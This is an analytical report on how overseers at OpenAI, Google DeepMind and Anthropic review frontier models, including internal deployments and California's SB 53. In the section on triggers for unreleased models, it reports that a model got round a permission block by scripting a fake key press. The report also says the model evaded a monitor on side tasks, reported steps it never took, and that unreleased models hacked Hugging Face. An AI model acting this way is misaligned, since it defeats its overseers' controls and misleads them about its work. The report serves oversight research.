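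Kolter's court testimony is the best public evidence that the committee's power is real. As its chair, he had an interest in presenting the committee as effective, but he was testifying in court. His account leaves out most of what an outsider would want to know, such as which models the committee delayed, for how long and why. Two delays over a dangerous capability would be much more significant than two over missing paperwork. Kolter also did not describe the committee permanently blocking a model.

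The informal delays may be more revealing than the formal ones. If a question from the committee can hold up a launch, the company must be waiting for the committee's answer before it goes ahead. That looks more like a power to approve releases than a power to halt them, and it fits the memorandum's reference to an approval right that matched existing practice. At least for major releases, the SSC may have more power in practice than it appears to have in the Preparedness Framework.

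### Astra and the summer of 2026

OpenAI held back work on its models at least twice between August and September 2026, but it is hard to tell what part the committee played. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out Critical cybersecurity abilities in Astra, one of its upcoming models. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI should in this situation halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The framework itself didn't specify any such safeguards.

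By then the company was also dealing with its unreleased models' hack of Hugging Face. It was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* adds that OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, while it strengthened its safeguards.

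OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August. Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical level. At that level, a model with the right tools could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Not For Private Gain objected that OpenAI still hadn't updated the framework and was improvising its safeguards. These included isolated test environments, restricted network access and extra monitoring.

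The criticism is fair, though the conduct it describes doesn't quite amount to a breach. OpenAI had written only that it "expect[ed]" to update the framework before a model became this capable, and it could argue that listing the new safeguards in public was enough to specify them. But an independent committee should help decide whether safeguards like these justify restarting. If the SSC's approval right extends to training, OpenAI should have needed the committee's agreement. The company hasn't made clear whether it asked.

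The other delay was to the release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI postponed on 28 September because of concerns among its researchers, according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. The SSC may have asked for the delay, agreed to it or only heard about it, and counting the delay alongside Kolter's two requests without knowing which would be a mistake.

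OpenAI's thinking has meanwhile moved towards earlier checks. On the day it delayed GPT-6.1 Astra, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. OpenAI was still working on a framework to put this into practice. By November, *Managing frontier AI risk* had divided OpenAI's safeguards between research, internal deployment and external deployment. OpenAI specifically mentioned only the last of these stages, release, when it confirmed to the two states the committee's power to halt.

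### Doubts about the committee's strength

In the Associated Press article, Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the small AI policy nonprofit Encode, thought Kolter was a good choice and was "cautiously optimistic", particularly if the committee could hire staff. But he also gave an early version of the critics' case, warning that the commitments might turn out to be "words on paper", depending on how seriously the board members took them.

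Part of this doubt had eased by September 2026, when Calvin and others signed Not For Private Gain's report. The report rates OpenAI as compliant with its commitment on halting releases, because of Kolter's testimony. The committee's power to halt releases can therefore no longer fairly be called untested, although nobody outside OpenAI can judge how hard the test was.

The complaint about loose wording has held up better. OpenAI hasn't published its interpretation of "safety and security", the phrase that determines what the committee may approve. The critics want to know, for example, whether the SSC reviewed the company's contract with the Pentagon and whether it had any say in the decisions that led to the Hugging Face hack. OpenAI has said the SSC will oversee the investigation into the hack, but this doesn't settle what the SSC could have done beforehand.

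Calvin's condition about staff also seems unmet. The members are part-time, and the September report found no public evidence that the nonprofit had anyone dedicated to overseeing the PBC. The memorandum, however, lets the nonprofit demand the staff and model access it reasonably needs, free of charge, and gives the nonprofit's board the final say if the PBC disagrees. If the committee is short of staff, this may be because the nonprofit has not insisted on having more.

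At the Musk trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs the boards of both the nonprofit and the PBC, called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and said the PBC was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". Critics took this as a sign that OpenAI's leaders had forgotten what they promised. Taylor was answering a question about safety researchers, so the remark may not mean much, but "grantmaking organization" was an odd description of a nonprofit whose committee can stop the PBC from releasing a model.

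The critics also point out that a delay could cost the nonprofit money. When OpenAI reorganised, the nonprofit received shares worth about $130 billion, and it will receive more if the PBC's shares grow at least tenfold in value within 15 years. Not For Private Gain warns that this target could bias the committee towards speed. Members aren't supposed to consider money in safety decisions, but an outsider would struggle to prove that they had done so.

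OpenAI doesn't appear to have answered these criticisms point by point. The attorneys general responded mainly with warnings when the reorganisation went through. Rob Bonta of California promised to keep "a close eye on OpenAI", and Jennings said her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom". Either could in principle intervene if the committee allowed a dangerous model to be released for commercial reasons. They would probably have to show that the committee's members failed in their duties, which is harder than showing that they made a poor decision. They might also hear of the problem late, because the regular meetings the memorandum guarantees to California are with senior PBC staff and a different committee of the nonprofit's board.

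## Authority to review: Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council

An overseer with authority to review a project may or may not have the power to stop it. Some projects can't go ahead without the reviewer's consent, as when a hospital's ethics committee considers a medical trial. In other cases the reviewer only advises, and the people running the project can proceed whatever the advice.

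The authority of Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council (RSC) is unclear. Google describes the council's everyday work as advice, but for part of 2025 the company's safety framework listed the RSC among the bodies that could approve plans for a model nearing a dangerous ability. Google removed the council's name from the framework that September, and in February 2026 it wrote that a group called Launch Review approves model releases. The RSC may still have a veto somewhere in this process, but neither the current framework nor Google's account of its launch reviews establishes one.

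### What the council does

According to Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* page, the RSC evaluates Google DeepMind's work, including its collaborations, against Google's AI Principles, a general statement of how the company intends to develop AI. It also advises research and product teams on their "highest impact work". The council covers a wider range of work than Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, since it could review a scientific partnership as well as a new Gemini model. But Google doesn't explain who decides which work has the highest impact, or how early a team has to bring it to the council.

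We found no public list of the council's members other than its two co-chairs, Ibrahim and King, who are both company executives. King helped lead work on the 2025 version of the safety framework, and Ibrahim contributed to it. They therefore helped write rules that the council might later have to apply. Anthropic's officer has a similar dual role.

Google's model cards from 2025 appear to give the council a larger role. A model card is a short document summarizing a model's main features, limits and test results. The cards for some Gemini models seem to describe the council as commenting on early safety assessments, reviewing later test results and making release decisions. If so, the council had authority over at least some launches that year. Launch Review may since have taken over that authority, or may be the meeting where the council exercises it.

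### Four other groups

Several other bodies at Google have similar names or neighbouring jobs:

- The AGI Safety Council concentrates on extreme risks from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people at most intellectual tasks. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, leads it. Google DeepMind (2025) describes it as analysing these risks and recommending safety measures, in close cooperation with the RSC.
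- The Google Trust & Compliance Council appears, from its name, to serve Google as a whole. Google DeepMind has listed it as a possible approver under the safety framework without describing its work.
- The Launch Review forum, part of Google DeepMind, "approves model releases", according to Google's *Progress Report* (2026). Applications built on the models go through separate reviews.
- The AGI Futures Council brings together senior Google managers and directors of Alphabet, Google's parent company. It offers recommendations on the long-term opportunities and risks of AGI.

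Google's description of these governance forums in the progress report includes Launch Review and the AGI Futures Council but not the RSC. That could mean the RSC has lost importance, or only that Google was describing the forums closest to launches and the board.

### Who approves at a danger threshold

Google DeepMind builds its safety framework around Critical Capability Levels. These are the points at which a model without extra safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon or by greatly speeding up AI research. An alert threshold a little below each level is meant to warn staff before a model reaches that level.

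Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) required staff to prepare a response plan when a model reached an alert threshold. "Appropriate corporate governance bodies" then had to review and approve the plan. Google gave three examples: the AGI Safety Council, the RSC "and/or" the Trust & Compliance Council. The RSC's approval was not compulsory, because another council could apparently approve the plan instead. Google didn't explain what would happen if one council approved a plan and another objected.

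This was still a substantial power, whoever used it, because a response plan could put a model's release or further development on hold until adequate safeguards were ready. A council considering the plan might therefore have been deciding whether training should continue. The AGI Safety Council was also responsible for periodically reviewing how well the company was carrying out the framework.

Seven months later, Google removed most of this. Under version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from September 2025, staff still respond to an alert threshold with a plan, but no council has to approve it. The plan's approval was the only one for which Google had named the RSC. Version 3.0 also drops the sentence about putting development on hold. It still requires an approval at a later stage, when an "appropriate governance function" must accept a model's safety case, a reasoned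 argument that safeguards have reduced severe risks to an acceptable level. Version 2.0 had also required an unnamed governance body to accept the safety case before general release.

The current edition of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) appears to be version 3.1, published in April. In a new three-sentence section on governance, Google calls its internal structure "well-established and comprehensive". The section mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews, with procedures for escalating problems, but does not name any council.

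*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post by a GovAI staff member, criticizes this section for not explaining who is responsible for which decisions, who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree. The post is otherwise fairly positive. It welcomes the update's stronger security and new thresholds for less severe harms, and tentatively approves of Google's apparent decision not to follow Anthropic and OpenAI in writing a separate document for regulators. Having a single framework avoids two sets of rules that don't match, but it also means Google has no such document to supply the missing detail.

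If a framework doesn't name who approves a decision, an outsider can't check whether the right people consented, or whether the same people were also responsible for getting the model out on time. The practical reason to leave names out is that they can go out of date. Google reorganised its AI division only four months after publishing version 3.1, and a framework that assigned decisions to particular committees might already have needed correcting. But a company can easily update a name, and Anthropic names the office that approves its Risk Reports even though it changes its policy every few weeks.

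### From evaluation to launch

Before a new frontier model's first release outside Google, staff normally assess how close it is to each of the framework's thresholds. They try to give it suitable tools and enough computing power to show what skilled users could do with it. Google also runs broader tests that have little to do with catastrophes, such as checks on child safety. It has red teams, which try to make models misbehave, and one of them completed more than 350 exercises in 2025. The council cannot study all of this in detail, so its members must rely heavily on summaries.

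If the model doesn't reach any threshold, Google DeepMind treats the model's severe risks as acceptable, and the framework doesn't require a governance function to review them. If it does reach one, staff develop safeguards and assess how much risk remains. For a Critical Capability Level, they also prepare a safety case. Google DeepMind can't release the model to the public until the governance function decides that the remaining risk is acceptable. Some high-risk uses inside Google need the same approval.

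Version 3.1 moves this decision earlier for some models by introducing Tracked Capability Levels, which are lower thresholds for harm that would be "significant" but not "severe". One covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Another covers models that understand their own situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out that they would significantly undermine human control.

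If evaluators initially conclude that a model falls just short of every threshold, the framework doesn't require anyone to give formal consent. That conclusion could be a close call, since Google acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". A second opinion from the RSC would be especially useful here, but the framework doesn't require one.

Updated versions of a model get a lighter check, in which staff look at things like the new version's size and its scores on general tests. They repeat the full assessment only if the version is meaningfully more capable and Google believes that this could undermine its earlier reasons for accepting the risk. Staff compare each version with the last fully assessed one, which should prevent a string of small improvements from adding up unnoticed. Google hasn't specified who decides when an improvement is large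 enough to matter.

When judging whether the risk of misuse is acceptable, the governance function can also consider marginal risk by comparing the model with competitors' public models. Unlike Anthropic's policy, Google's framework doesn't require board approval when this comparison is a major factor in the decision.

The last stage is Launch Review. On the public evidence, this forum makes the final decision on a model's release, although Google's description doesn't identify its members or chair. It may also be the framework's "appropriate governance function", in which case a single meeting could decide both whether the risk is acceptable and whether to launch. The RSC might advise that meeting, supply some of its members or have no part in it. Google also hasn't explained whether the head of Google DeepMind or Google's chief executive could overrule the forum.

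The release of Gemini 3 in November 2025 illustrates that Google discloses much more about its testing than about its decision-making. Google gave the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, early access to the model and obtained assessments from independent evaluators, including Apollo Research. At launch, it published a report on how the model measured up against the Critical Capability Levels and "why we ultimately deemed it safe to deploy". That wording comes from the progress report's summary of these steps, which identifies the decision-maker only as "we".

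### The late model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google hasn't always published its documentation on time. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 without a model card. Google said the release was experimental and the card would follow when the model became generally available. It published a short card in mid-April, which outside experts criticised for lacking detail about safety.

The dispute resumed in August 2025, when 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking international AI safety commitments. Google had signed those commitments, which include promises of transparency, at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The company replied that it was keeping them. Its distinction between experimental and finished models makes sense for a trial with a few testers, but less so once large numbers of people can use the model, since they face the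 same risks whatever the release is called.

Version 2.0 of the safety framework, then in force, made a similar distinction. It required a governance body to accept a model's safety case only before "general availability", which Google DeepMind defined as public release for production use without significant restrictions. The company could therefore have put an experimental model into wide use before that review was due, even if the model had reached a Critical Capability Level. No public evidence shows that Gemini 2.5 Pro missed a review it should have had.

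Google has since closed most of that gap. Version 3.0 extended the requirement to external deployments in general. Version 3.1 lets the governance function waive the full capability assessment for low-risk releases. But its example is a release to a small number of trusted testers, and a widely available "experimental" model would be hard to fit into that category. The framework still doesn't require Google to publish a model card by launch day.

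Reporting seems to have improved with Gemini 3, whose safety report was released with the model. In late July 2026, Gemini 3 Pro was still the only model listed under safety reports on Google DeepMind's frontier safety page, though the company may have posted reports on other models elsewhere.

### A council with no public record

Google doesn't appear to have published the RSC's charter, its full membership or any record of its votes. No refusal by the council is publicly known, and nobody is known to have testified about it as Kolter did about OpenAI's committee. The council's influence could therefore range from discussion alone to an effective veto.

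Google's 2026 reorganisation makes even the older descriptions of the council less reliable. According to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, which draws on Wall Street Journal reporting, the responsibility team that Google moved into its global affairs organisation had tested models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks and studied chatbots' psychological effects. Some staff feared losing access to the Gemini developers' work. A few asked to transfer to research teams staying in DeepMind, and Google turned them down. The company said that bringing its responsibility teams closer together would make them better able to inform the safety of its models.

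These fears, which staff voiced before the move, don't prove that it weakened any review. But if the RSC had been using this team's results, some of its evidence now comes from people outside Google DeepMind, who may find it harder to learn what the developers are building.

Koray Kavukcuoglu, who took over Google DeepMind in August, oversees the development of Gemini and reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Announcing the change with Hassabis, Pichai told staff, "We have to accelerate all this work". If Launch Review wanted to go ahead with a launch that the council advised against, the council would presumably have to persuade Kavukcuoglu and Pichai.

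## When an unreleased model must come before an overseer

A trigger is an event that obliges a company to put a model before an overseer. It may be a release, a test result, a new use of the model or a scheduled date. Without a trigger, an overseer has to rely on somebody mentioning the model, or already know enough to ask about it.

Release is a convenient trigger for review because nobody can dispute when it happened, but a company may use a model for weeks or months before then, and a lot can go wrong in that time. Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, according to the model's system card, Anthropic's long technical report on it. The company's public assessment of the model's alignment risks is dated 7 April, six weeks later. Anthropic observed a few dozen significant incidents during internal use, nearly all involving earlier versions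 of the model. Its monitoring also picked up odd behaviour. In one case, Anthropic's software had blocked an early version from starting a second AI agent with the permission checks turned off. The model started the agent with the checks on, then wrote a script that imitated a key press to approve the agent's actions.

If a developer had to tell an overseer about models only at release, the overseer could have missed all of this and might never have heard of Model 2.

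### Anthropic's written triggers

Anthropic has published the most detailed triggers for internal models. Under version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a Risk Report must cover every publicly deployed model, as well as any internal model that Anthropic has determined could pose significantly greater risks than the models in an earlier Risk Report. The only risks that count for internal models are high-stakes misalignment, in which a model in a position to do great damage acts against people's intentions, and automated research. The ability to design biological weapons wouldn't by itself bring an internal model into a Risk Report, presumably because Anthropic worries more about customers misusing that ability than about its own staff doing so.

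Anthropic must include any internal model that it is deploying for "large-scale, fully autonomous research". This trigger is sensible because it depends on what the model is doing, not on a disputed test score. But the policy defines neither "large-scale" nor "fully autonomous". If a thousand copies of a model ran experiments all night and a researcher looked over the results each morning, Anthropic could perhaps argue that the research wasn't fully autonomous.

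Between Risk Reports, Anthropic must also publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater misalignment or research risks than any model it has already analysed publicly. The 30 days don't start when the model is first used, and Anthropic has set no deadline for making the determination.

Publishing an analysis should normally involve the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), though it isn't the same as telling the officer. Anthropic explained in the Mythos Preview system card that updates to a Risk Report generally go through the same internal process as the report itself, and that the RSO makes the "ultimate determination" about how a new model affects the earlier analysis.

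Both triggers depend on Anthropic's own judgment, and Model 2 shows how much discretion that leaves. In one internal test, models had to diagnose problems that Anthropic's researchers had already solved. Mowshowitz reports that Model 2 scored 62.8%, against 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. On a broader index of capabilities, though, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead, which he equates to about a month of progress. He suspects the index understates the difference. Overall, Anthropic judged Model 2 "slightly more capable" than Mythos 5, according to the August report as quoted in *making sense of the misalignment risk model*.

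Whether Model 2 met the test depends on which models it is compared with. The February Risk Report covered models only up to Claude Opus 4.6, which is much weaker, so Model 2 probably belonged in the August report, and Anthropic included it. The 30-day rule is harder to apply because it compares a model with everything Anthropic has publicly analysed, including Mythos 5. Someone could have called the added risk significant based on the research test or minor based on the index.

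Mowshowitz no longer takes such thresholds literally. He expects a developer to change or work around a threshold if a model technically crosses it but seems harmless, and to treat a model that seems dangerous as having crossed it even if it technically hasn't. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly made good release decisions on this basis. He would still prefer them to honour their thresholds even when that seems unnecessary, because people in a hurry to release something are good at finding excuses.

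Mythos Preview had already raised a similar problem. Its internal use began on the day version 3.0 of the policy took effect, and the first Risk Report under that version came out the same month without an assessment of the model. This was not necessarily a breach, because the rule depended, then as now, on what Anthropic had determined, and it may not have determined much about a model its staff had only just started using. But Anthropic was already worried enough to give the model an unprecedented review before letting staff use it widely. A trigger based on first use, or on a review like that one, would have been much harder to overlook.

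### Temporary internal deployment

For most of 2026, Anthropic also had a published goal of auditing models for alignment, which gave the RSO a specific part in internal deployments. The goal was part of the company's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of dated safety targets, and *Previous goals* (Anthropic, 2026) preserves its text. If a new model was significantly more capable than those in the last Risk Report, Anthropic would finish the audit before releasing it to the public. It would audit an internal model that could pose notable new risks within "a reasonable period of time" after deployment.

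In the meantime, the RSO "can (and usually will)" allow a temporary internal deployment. Anthropic then had to complete the audit and seek another approval, again within a reasonable period. Its Risk Reports would examine these decisions.

Anthropic was unusually frank in the bracketed phrase, since few companies announce in advance that their overseer will normally agree. The arrangement still had some value, because it brought a new internal deployment to the RSO twice, before and after the audit. Deploying early may also make the audit better, since monitored use in ordinary work can reveal behaviour that tests miss. But staff may have come to depend on the model by the time of the second approval, and refusing would then mean taking away a tool in the middle of their work. Anthropic also set no maximum length for a "temporary" deployment.

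Under the Responsible Scaling Policy, the roadmap's goals are public targets against which Anthropic grades itself, not hard commitments. Anthropic retired this goal on 19 October 2026, 18 days after its target date. It said it had kept Claude's constitution, the document describing how it wants its models to behave, public and up to date, and was now using interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings, in its alignment assessments. It also said it had tested those assessments less extensively than it intended, and had stopped routinely checking samples of training data against the constitution because the checks found nothing that other reviews had missed. Anthropic didn't mention temporary internal deployments in its explanation, so it seems to have dropped the sentence about the RSO only because that sentence was part of a larger goal.

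Nothing equivalent had replaced it by late November. In the current roadmap, Anthropic (2026) promises to think further about which alignment goals would be most effective and to publish more later. Its only remaining specific promise is to update the public constitution within 90 days of relevant deployments, internal or external, of models trained on a newer version. Internal use can therefore still trigger an update to the public constitution, but not a review by the RSO.

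Anthropic declared on 10 November, 22 days after retiring the goal, that it had met its threshold for automated research. Its policy still includes a plan for systematic alignment assessments at that threshold, but doesn't require Anthropic to finish an assessment before staff start using a model. The RSO may well go on approving temporary deployments under the general duty to approve "relevant" ones, but outsiders no longer have a published description of how this works.

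### A 24-hour review before first use

The review of Mythos Preview is the best-documented case of a frontier developer checking a model before wide internal use. Anthropic had let staff use new versions of earlier models as soon as tests during training suggested they were ready. Staff could then run these early versions with coding tools that let a model take many actions without asking permission. Results during training had indicated that Mythos Preview would be much more capable, and Anthropic worried that a misaligned model could act against the company from inside its own systems.

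For 24 hours, Anthropic therefore kept the model away from those tools and let only a small group of testers use it. Specialists in alignment, interpretability and security ran about a dozen sets of tests in parallel. They checked whether the model was deliberately underperforming on tests of dangerous abilities. They also replayed a week of real requests from Anthropic's staff to see how the model would respond, and security specialists tried to get it to steal its own weights. The team summarized its findings in a single recommendation, which "research leadership" reviewed before the company allowed wider use.

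The RSO may have been one of those leaders, since Jared Kaplan, the last person known to have held the post, was also chief science officer. But Anthropic doesn't mention the RSO at this point in its account, though it does when describing how it updates its risk assessments. The public record therefore shows a defined role for the RSO in deciding what Mythos Preview meant for the last Risk Report, but not in deciding whether staff could start using the model.

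The team found no sign of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead. But it also found that the model was better than its predecessor at completing secret side tasks without a monitor noticing, and that it sometimes reported steps it hadn't carried out. The most worrying behaviour appeared only later, during monitored internal use. Anthropic blamed this partly on the short deadline, which had encouraged testers to look for blatant failures. The worst behaviour was also rare and tended to occur in long tasks, which were hard to simulate. Restricting access to a small group had made the trial safer but less like ordinary work.

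These limits are a reason to lengthen the review or follow it with a gradual rollout, not to drop it. Anthropic promised to repeat the review for future models, and its August Risk Report described a review and a limited first deployment for Model 2. But the promise appears in a system card, and version 3.4 of the policy doesn't require a review before first internal use, so a future model that seemed less alarming in training might not get one.

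### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework applies to agents used only within the company if they are significant and substantially advance what AI can do, as well as to frontier models that OpenAI plans to release. Before deploying such an agent internally, OpenAI should prepare a Capabilities Report for its Safety Advisory Group (SAG), as it would for a release. The framework refers these cases to the SAG and the chief executive, not to the Safety and Security Committee (SSC).

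The committee's triggers for review mostly concern releases, since company leaders brief it on the safety evaluations for major releases. The regular reports that OpenAI promised the committee in 2024 could easily include a model that staff were using internally, but OpenAI didn't say how often the reports would come or which models they had to cover. The agreement with California's attorney general doesn't specify when OpenAI has to tell the committee about a particular model either.

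At OpenAI, a model's abilities can also trigger action before the model is released, as Astra's cyber abilities did in August. Again, it is management that must act, and the framework doesn't require it to notify the committee when this happens.

Google DeepMind's trigger for reviewing internal deployments is narrower. When it introduced version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025, it extended its safety case reviews to large-scale internal deployments of models that had reached one of its thresholds for automating AI research, acknowledging that these deployments could be dangerous. Version 3.1 keeps an approval step for some high-risk internal uses.

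Google DeepMind normally carries out its full assessment before a new frontier model's first external release. If staff start using the model heavily before that assessment, they may not know whether it has reached the threshold that requires approval. Lighter tests during training could warn them, but Google hasn't published a rule that a full assessment must come before large-scale internal use. The framework also doesn't name the body that gives these approvals, so it isn't certain that any of these triggers leads to the Responsibility and Safety Council (RSC).

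### What the law adds

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain how the company assesses and manages catastrophic risk from using its own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around the people or systems overseeing it. It must also cover how the company reviews its assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or "use it extensively internally". The law doesn't define "extensively", and it lets each company choose who does the review.

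The definition of catastrophic risk matters too. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a legislative proposal, recommends following California's approach, under which the risk can come from a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model. By this definition, a model can pose a catastrophic risk even if its developer never releases it.

SB 53 also requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer gives the office in writing, and are exempt from public records requests. A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours to alert an authority if the incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Some of these incidents can happen entirely inside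 a company, such as a model deceiving its developer to escape controls in a way that significantly raises the risk of catastrophe.

These duties give outsiders some legal power over internal models, but they don't make all of a company's voluntary promises enforceable. Anthropic keeps the documents it uses to comply with SB 53 separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Breaking the policy's 30-day rule would therefore not necessarily break the law, although a misleading public statement about it might.

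New York will become the second state with such a law when its RAISE Act takes effect. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to amend it along the lines of California's law. The amended version gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee them. It wasn't due to take effect until 2027, so it didn't apply to the internal deployments of 2026.

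In the European Union, the trigger can come even earlier. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than a certain amount of computing power. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that amount or learning that it will. All three companies have signed the EU's Code of Practice, which sets out detailed commitments for complying with the Act. The code requires a full risk assessment before a model goes on the market, with lighter evaluations at points the developer chooses, such as when more people get access. But the Act mainly covers models on the European market, and its preamble excludes some purely internal uses. A developer that never intended to sell a model in Europe could argue that these duties didn't apply.

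### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

An early dispute over SB 53 concerned a released model, but it shows how hard it is to enforce a trigger that a company has written for itself. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that Sam Altman said was the first to reach the "High" level for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without safeguards that the framework required (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). These safeguards were meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

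OpenAI denied breaking the law. It argued that a model with a High cyber rating required these safeguards only if it also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. GPT-5.3-Codex hadn't shown that ability in OpenAI's tests, and the company's experts, including the SAG, agreed. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the safety report released with the model. It also admitted that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes.

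The critics weren't satisfied. Nathan Calvin of Encode thought the original wording was clear enough and that OpenAI had failed to follow it. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It argued that even if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, found the episode "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 lets companies choose and change their own plans, and requires only that they follow those plans and be honest about them.

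OpenAI's interpretation is reasonable on safety grounds, since a model that can't work alone for long has fewer chances to carry out sabotage. Its timing is harder to defend, because OpenAI explained the rule in the same report that announced the result, so nobody outside the company had a chance to object first.

California's attorney general could seek millions of dollars in penalties for a violation. The office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but wouldn't confirm or deny an investigation. No finding, penalty or settlement over the release has turned up since.

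The Midas Project could compare OpenAI's framework with its safety report because both were published. If OpenAI had applied the same interpretation to an agent used only by its own staff, the group would probably have had no report to examine.

### One model over 120 days

Suppose a developer finishes training a model on day 0 and gives it to 50 staff on day 10. On day 40 the model begins large-scale, fully autonomous research, and on day 120 the company releases it to the public as a major new product. The table shows when each company's published documents would require it to tell its overseer.

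| Day | Anthropic's RSO | OpenAI's SSC | Google DeepMind's RSC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: training ends | No clear duty | No clear duty | No clear duty |
| 10: 50 staff use it | Before use, if this is a "relevant" deployment | Only if a regular report covers it | No clear duty |
| 40: autonomous research | In time for a public analysis by day 70, if Anthropic decides on day 40 that the risks are significantly greater | Only if a regular report covers it | An unnamed body must approve if the model has reached certain thresholds |
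| 120: public release | Before release, if the model is significantly more capable | Before release | An unnamed body must approve if the model has reached a threshold |

At Anthropic, an unreleased model might have to come before an overseer as early as day 10. The RSO has to approve relevant deployments, and giving a powerful new model to 50 people ought to be relevant. But Anthropic hasn't defined "relevant", so the first date an outsider could hold it to is day 70, and that assumes Anthropic promptly determines that the model poses significantly greater risks. If it took until day 80 to decide, it would have until day 110 to publish. As a backstop, the next Risk Report would have to cover the model because the model does autonomous research. If the last report came out on day 0, the next would be due between roughly day 90 and day 180.

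OpenAI's SAG might have to review the model before day 10 or day 40, depending on when it counted as a significant agent that substantially advanced the frontier. The SSC has no equivalent date. OpenAI's 2024 announcement implies that the committee should be briefed on the model's safety evaluations before day 120, but it sets no minimum notice period, so a briefing on day 119 would apparently be enough. The committee might be involved sooner if its contractual approval right covers internal deployments. If OpenAI decided not to release the model, the briefing would no longer be expected.

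Google DeepMind's documents don't specify when the RSC must hear about the model. Another governance body might have to approve the autonomous research before day 40 or the release before day 120, and the RSC could be involved in either decision. If the model reached none of the thresholds, the framework wouldn't require even that other body to consider it, although Launch Review would still have to approve the release.

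California might learn about the model before some of these overseers do. If each company had sent its last summary on day 0 and kept to the three-month schedule, its next would reach the state's Office of Emergency Services around day 90. That summary would have to cover any assessment the company had made of catastrophic risk from using the model internally, but it could leave the model out if the company hadn't yet assessed that risk.

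## How information reaches an overseer, and how it has failed to

Even when a rule requires a company to submit a model to an overseer, somebody has to pass on the information, and that person can leave things out. OpenAI's board had this problem in 2022 and 2023, before the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) existed. One former director has testified that she learned about ChatGPT from Twitter. Another reportedly heard about an unapproved test of GPT-4 from an employee who took her aside after a meeting.

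### Four channels

An overseer can learn about a model by getting briefings from management, demanding information, inspecting models and records directly, or hearing from staff who report a concern. Some of these channels are much easier to defeat than others. Suppose a manager wants to hide an internal model from an overseer who would probably object to it.

If an overseer relies on briefings, a manager can hide a model just by leaving it out. The manager doesn't have to lie, and if someone notices the omission, the manager can say the project seemed too small or too early to mention. Honest briefings can also fail, because a summary for busy directors leaves out most of what happened, and the people who write it tend to share management's view of what is important.

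A right to demand information makes hiding the model riskier, because a direct question forces the manager to tell the truth, refuse or lie. But the overseer has to request something that would expose the project, such as a list of every model that staff are using, and not just ask about problems with the next release. A standing monthly request for that list would work even if the overseer suspected nothing.

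With direct access, the overseer can look at models, logs or computing records without going through the people who run the project. A manager who wanted to hide a project would have to falsify those records or keep the model off the systems that produce them, and would probably need help from engineers. The main weakness is that a large developer generates far more records than a small office can read, so a secret project with a dull name might go unnoticed for a long time.

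To block reports from staff, the manager has to keep everyone who knows about the model quiet, or keep them from realising there is anything to report. Compartmentalisation helps with both, because fewer people know about the project and each of them knows less. The manager could also try to influence whoever receives the reports. Staff reporting depends on employees being willing to risk their careers, but it can give an overseer information they would never have thought to ask for.

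### What each office receives

OpenAI designed the SSC mainly around briefings. In September 2024 OpenAI wrote that the committee "will be briefed by company leadership". The committee also receives regular reports on models before and after release, which the same leaders presumably prepare or approve. OpenAI wrote that the committee would "benefit from regular engagement" with representatives of the safety and security teams, who might mention problems that their leaders had left out. OpenAI didn't specify who would choose these representatives, or whether the committee could meet them without their managers.

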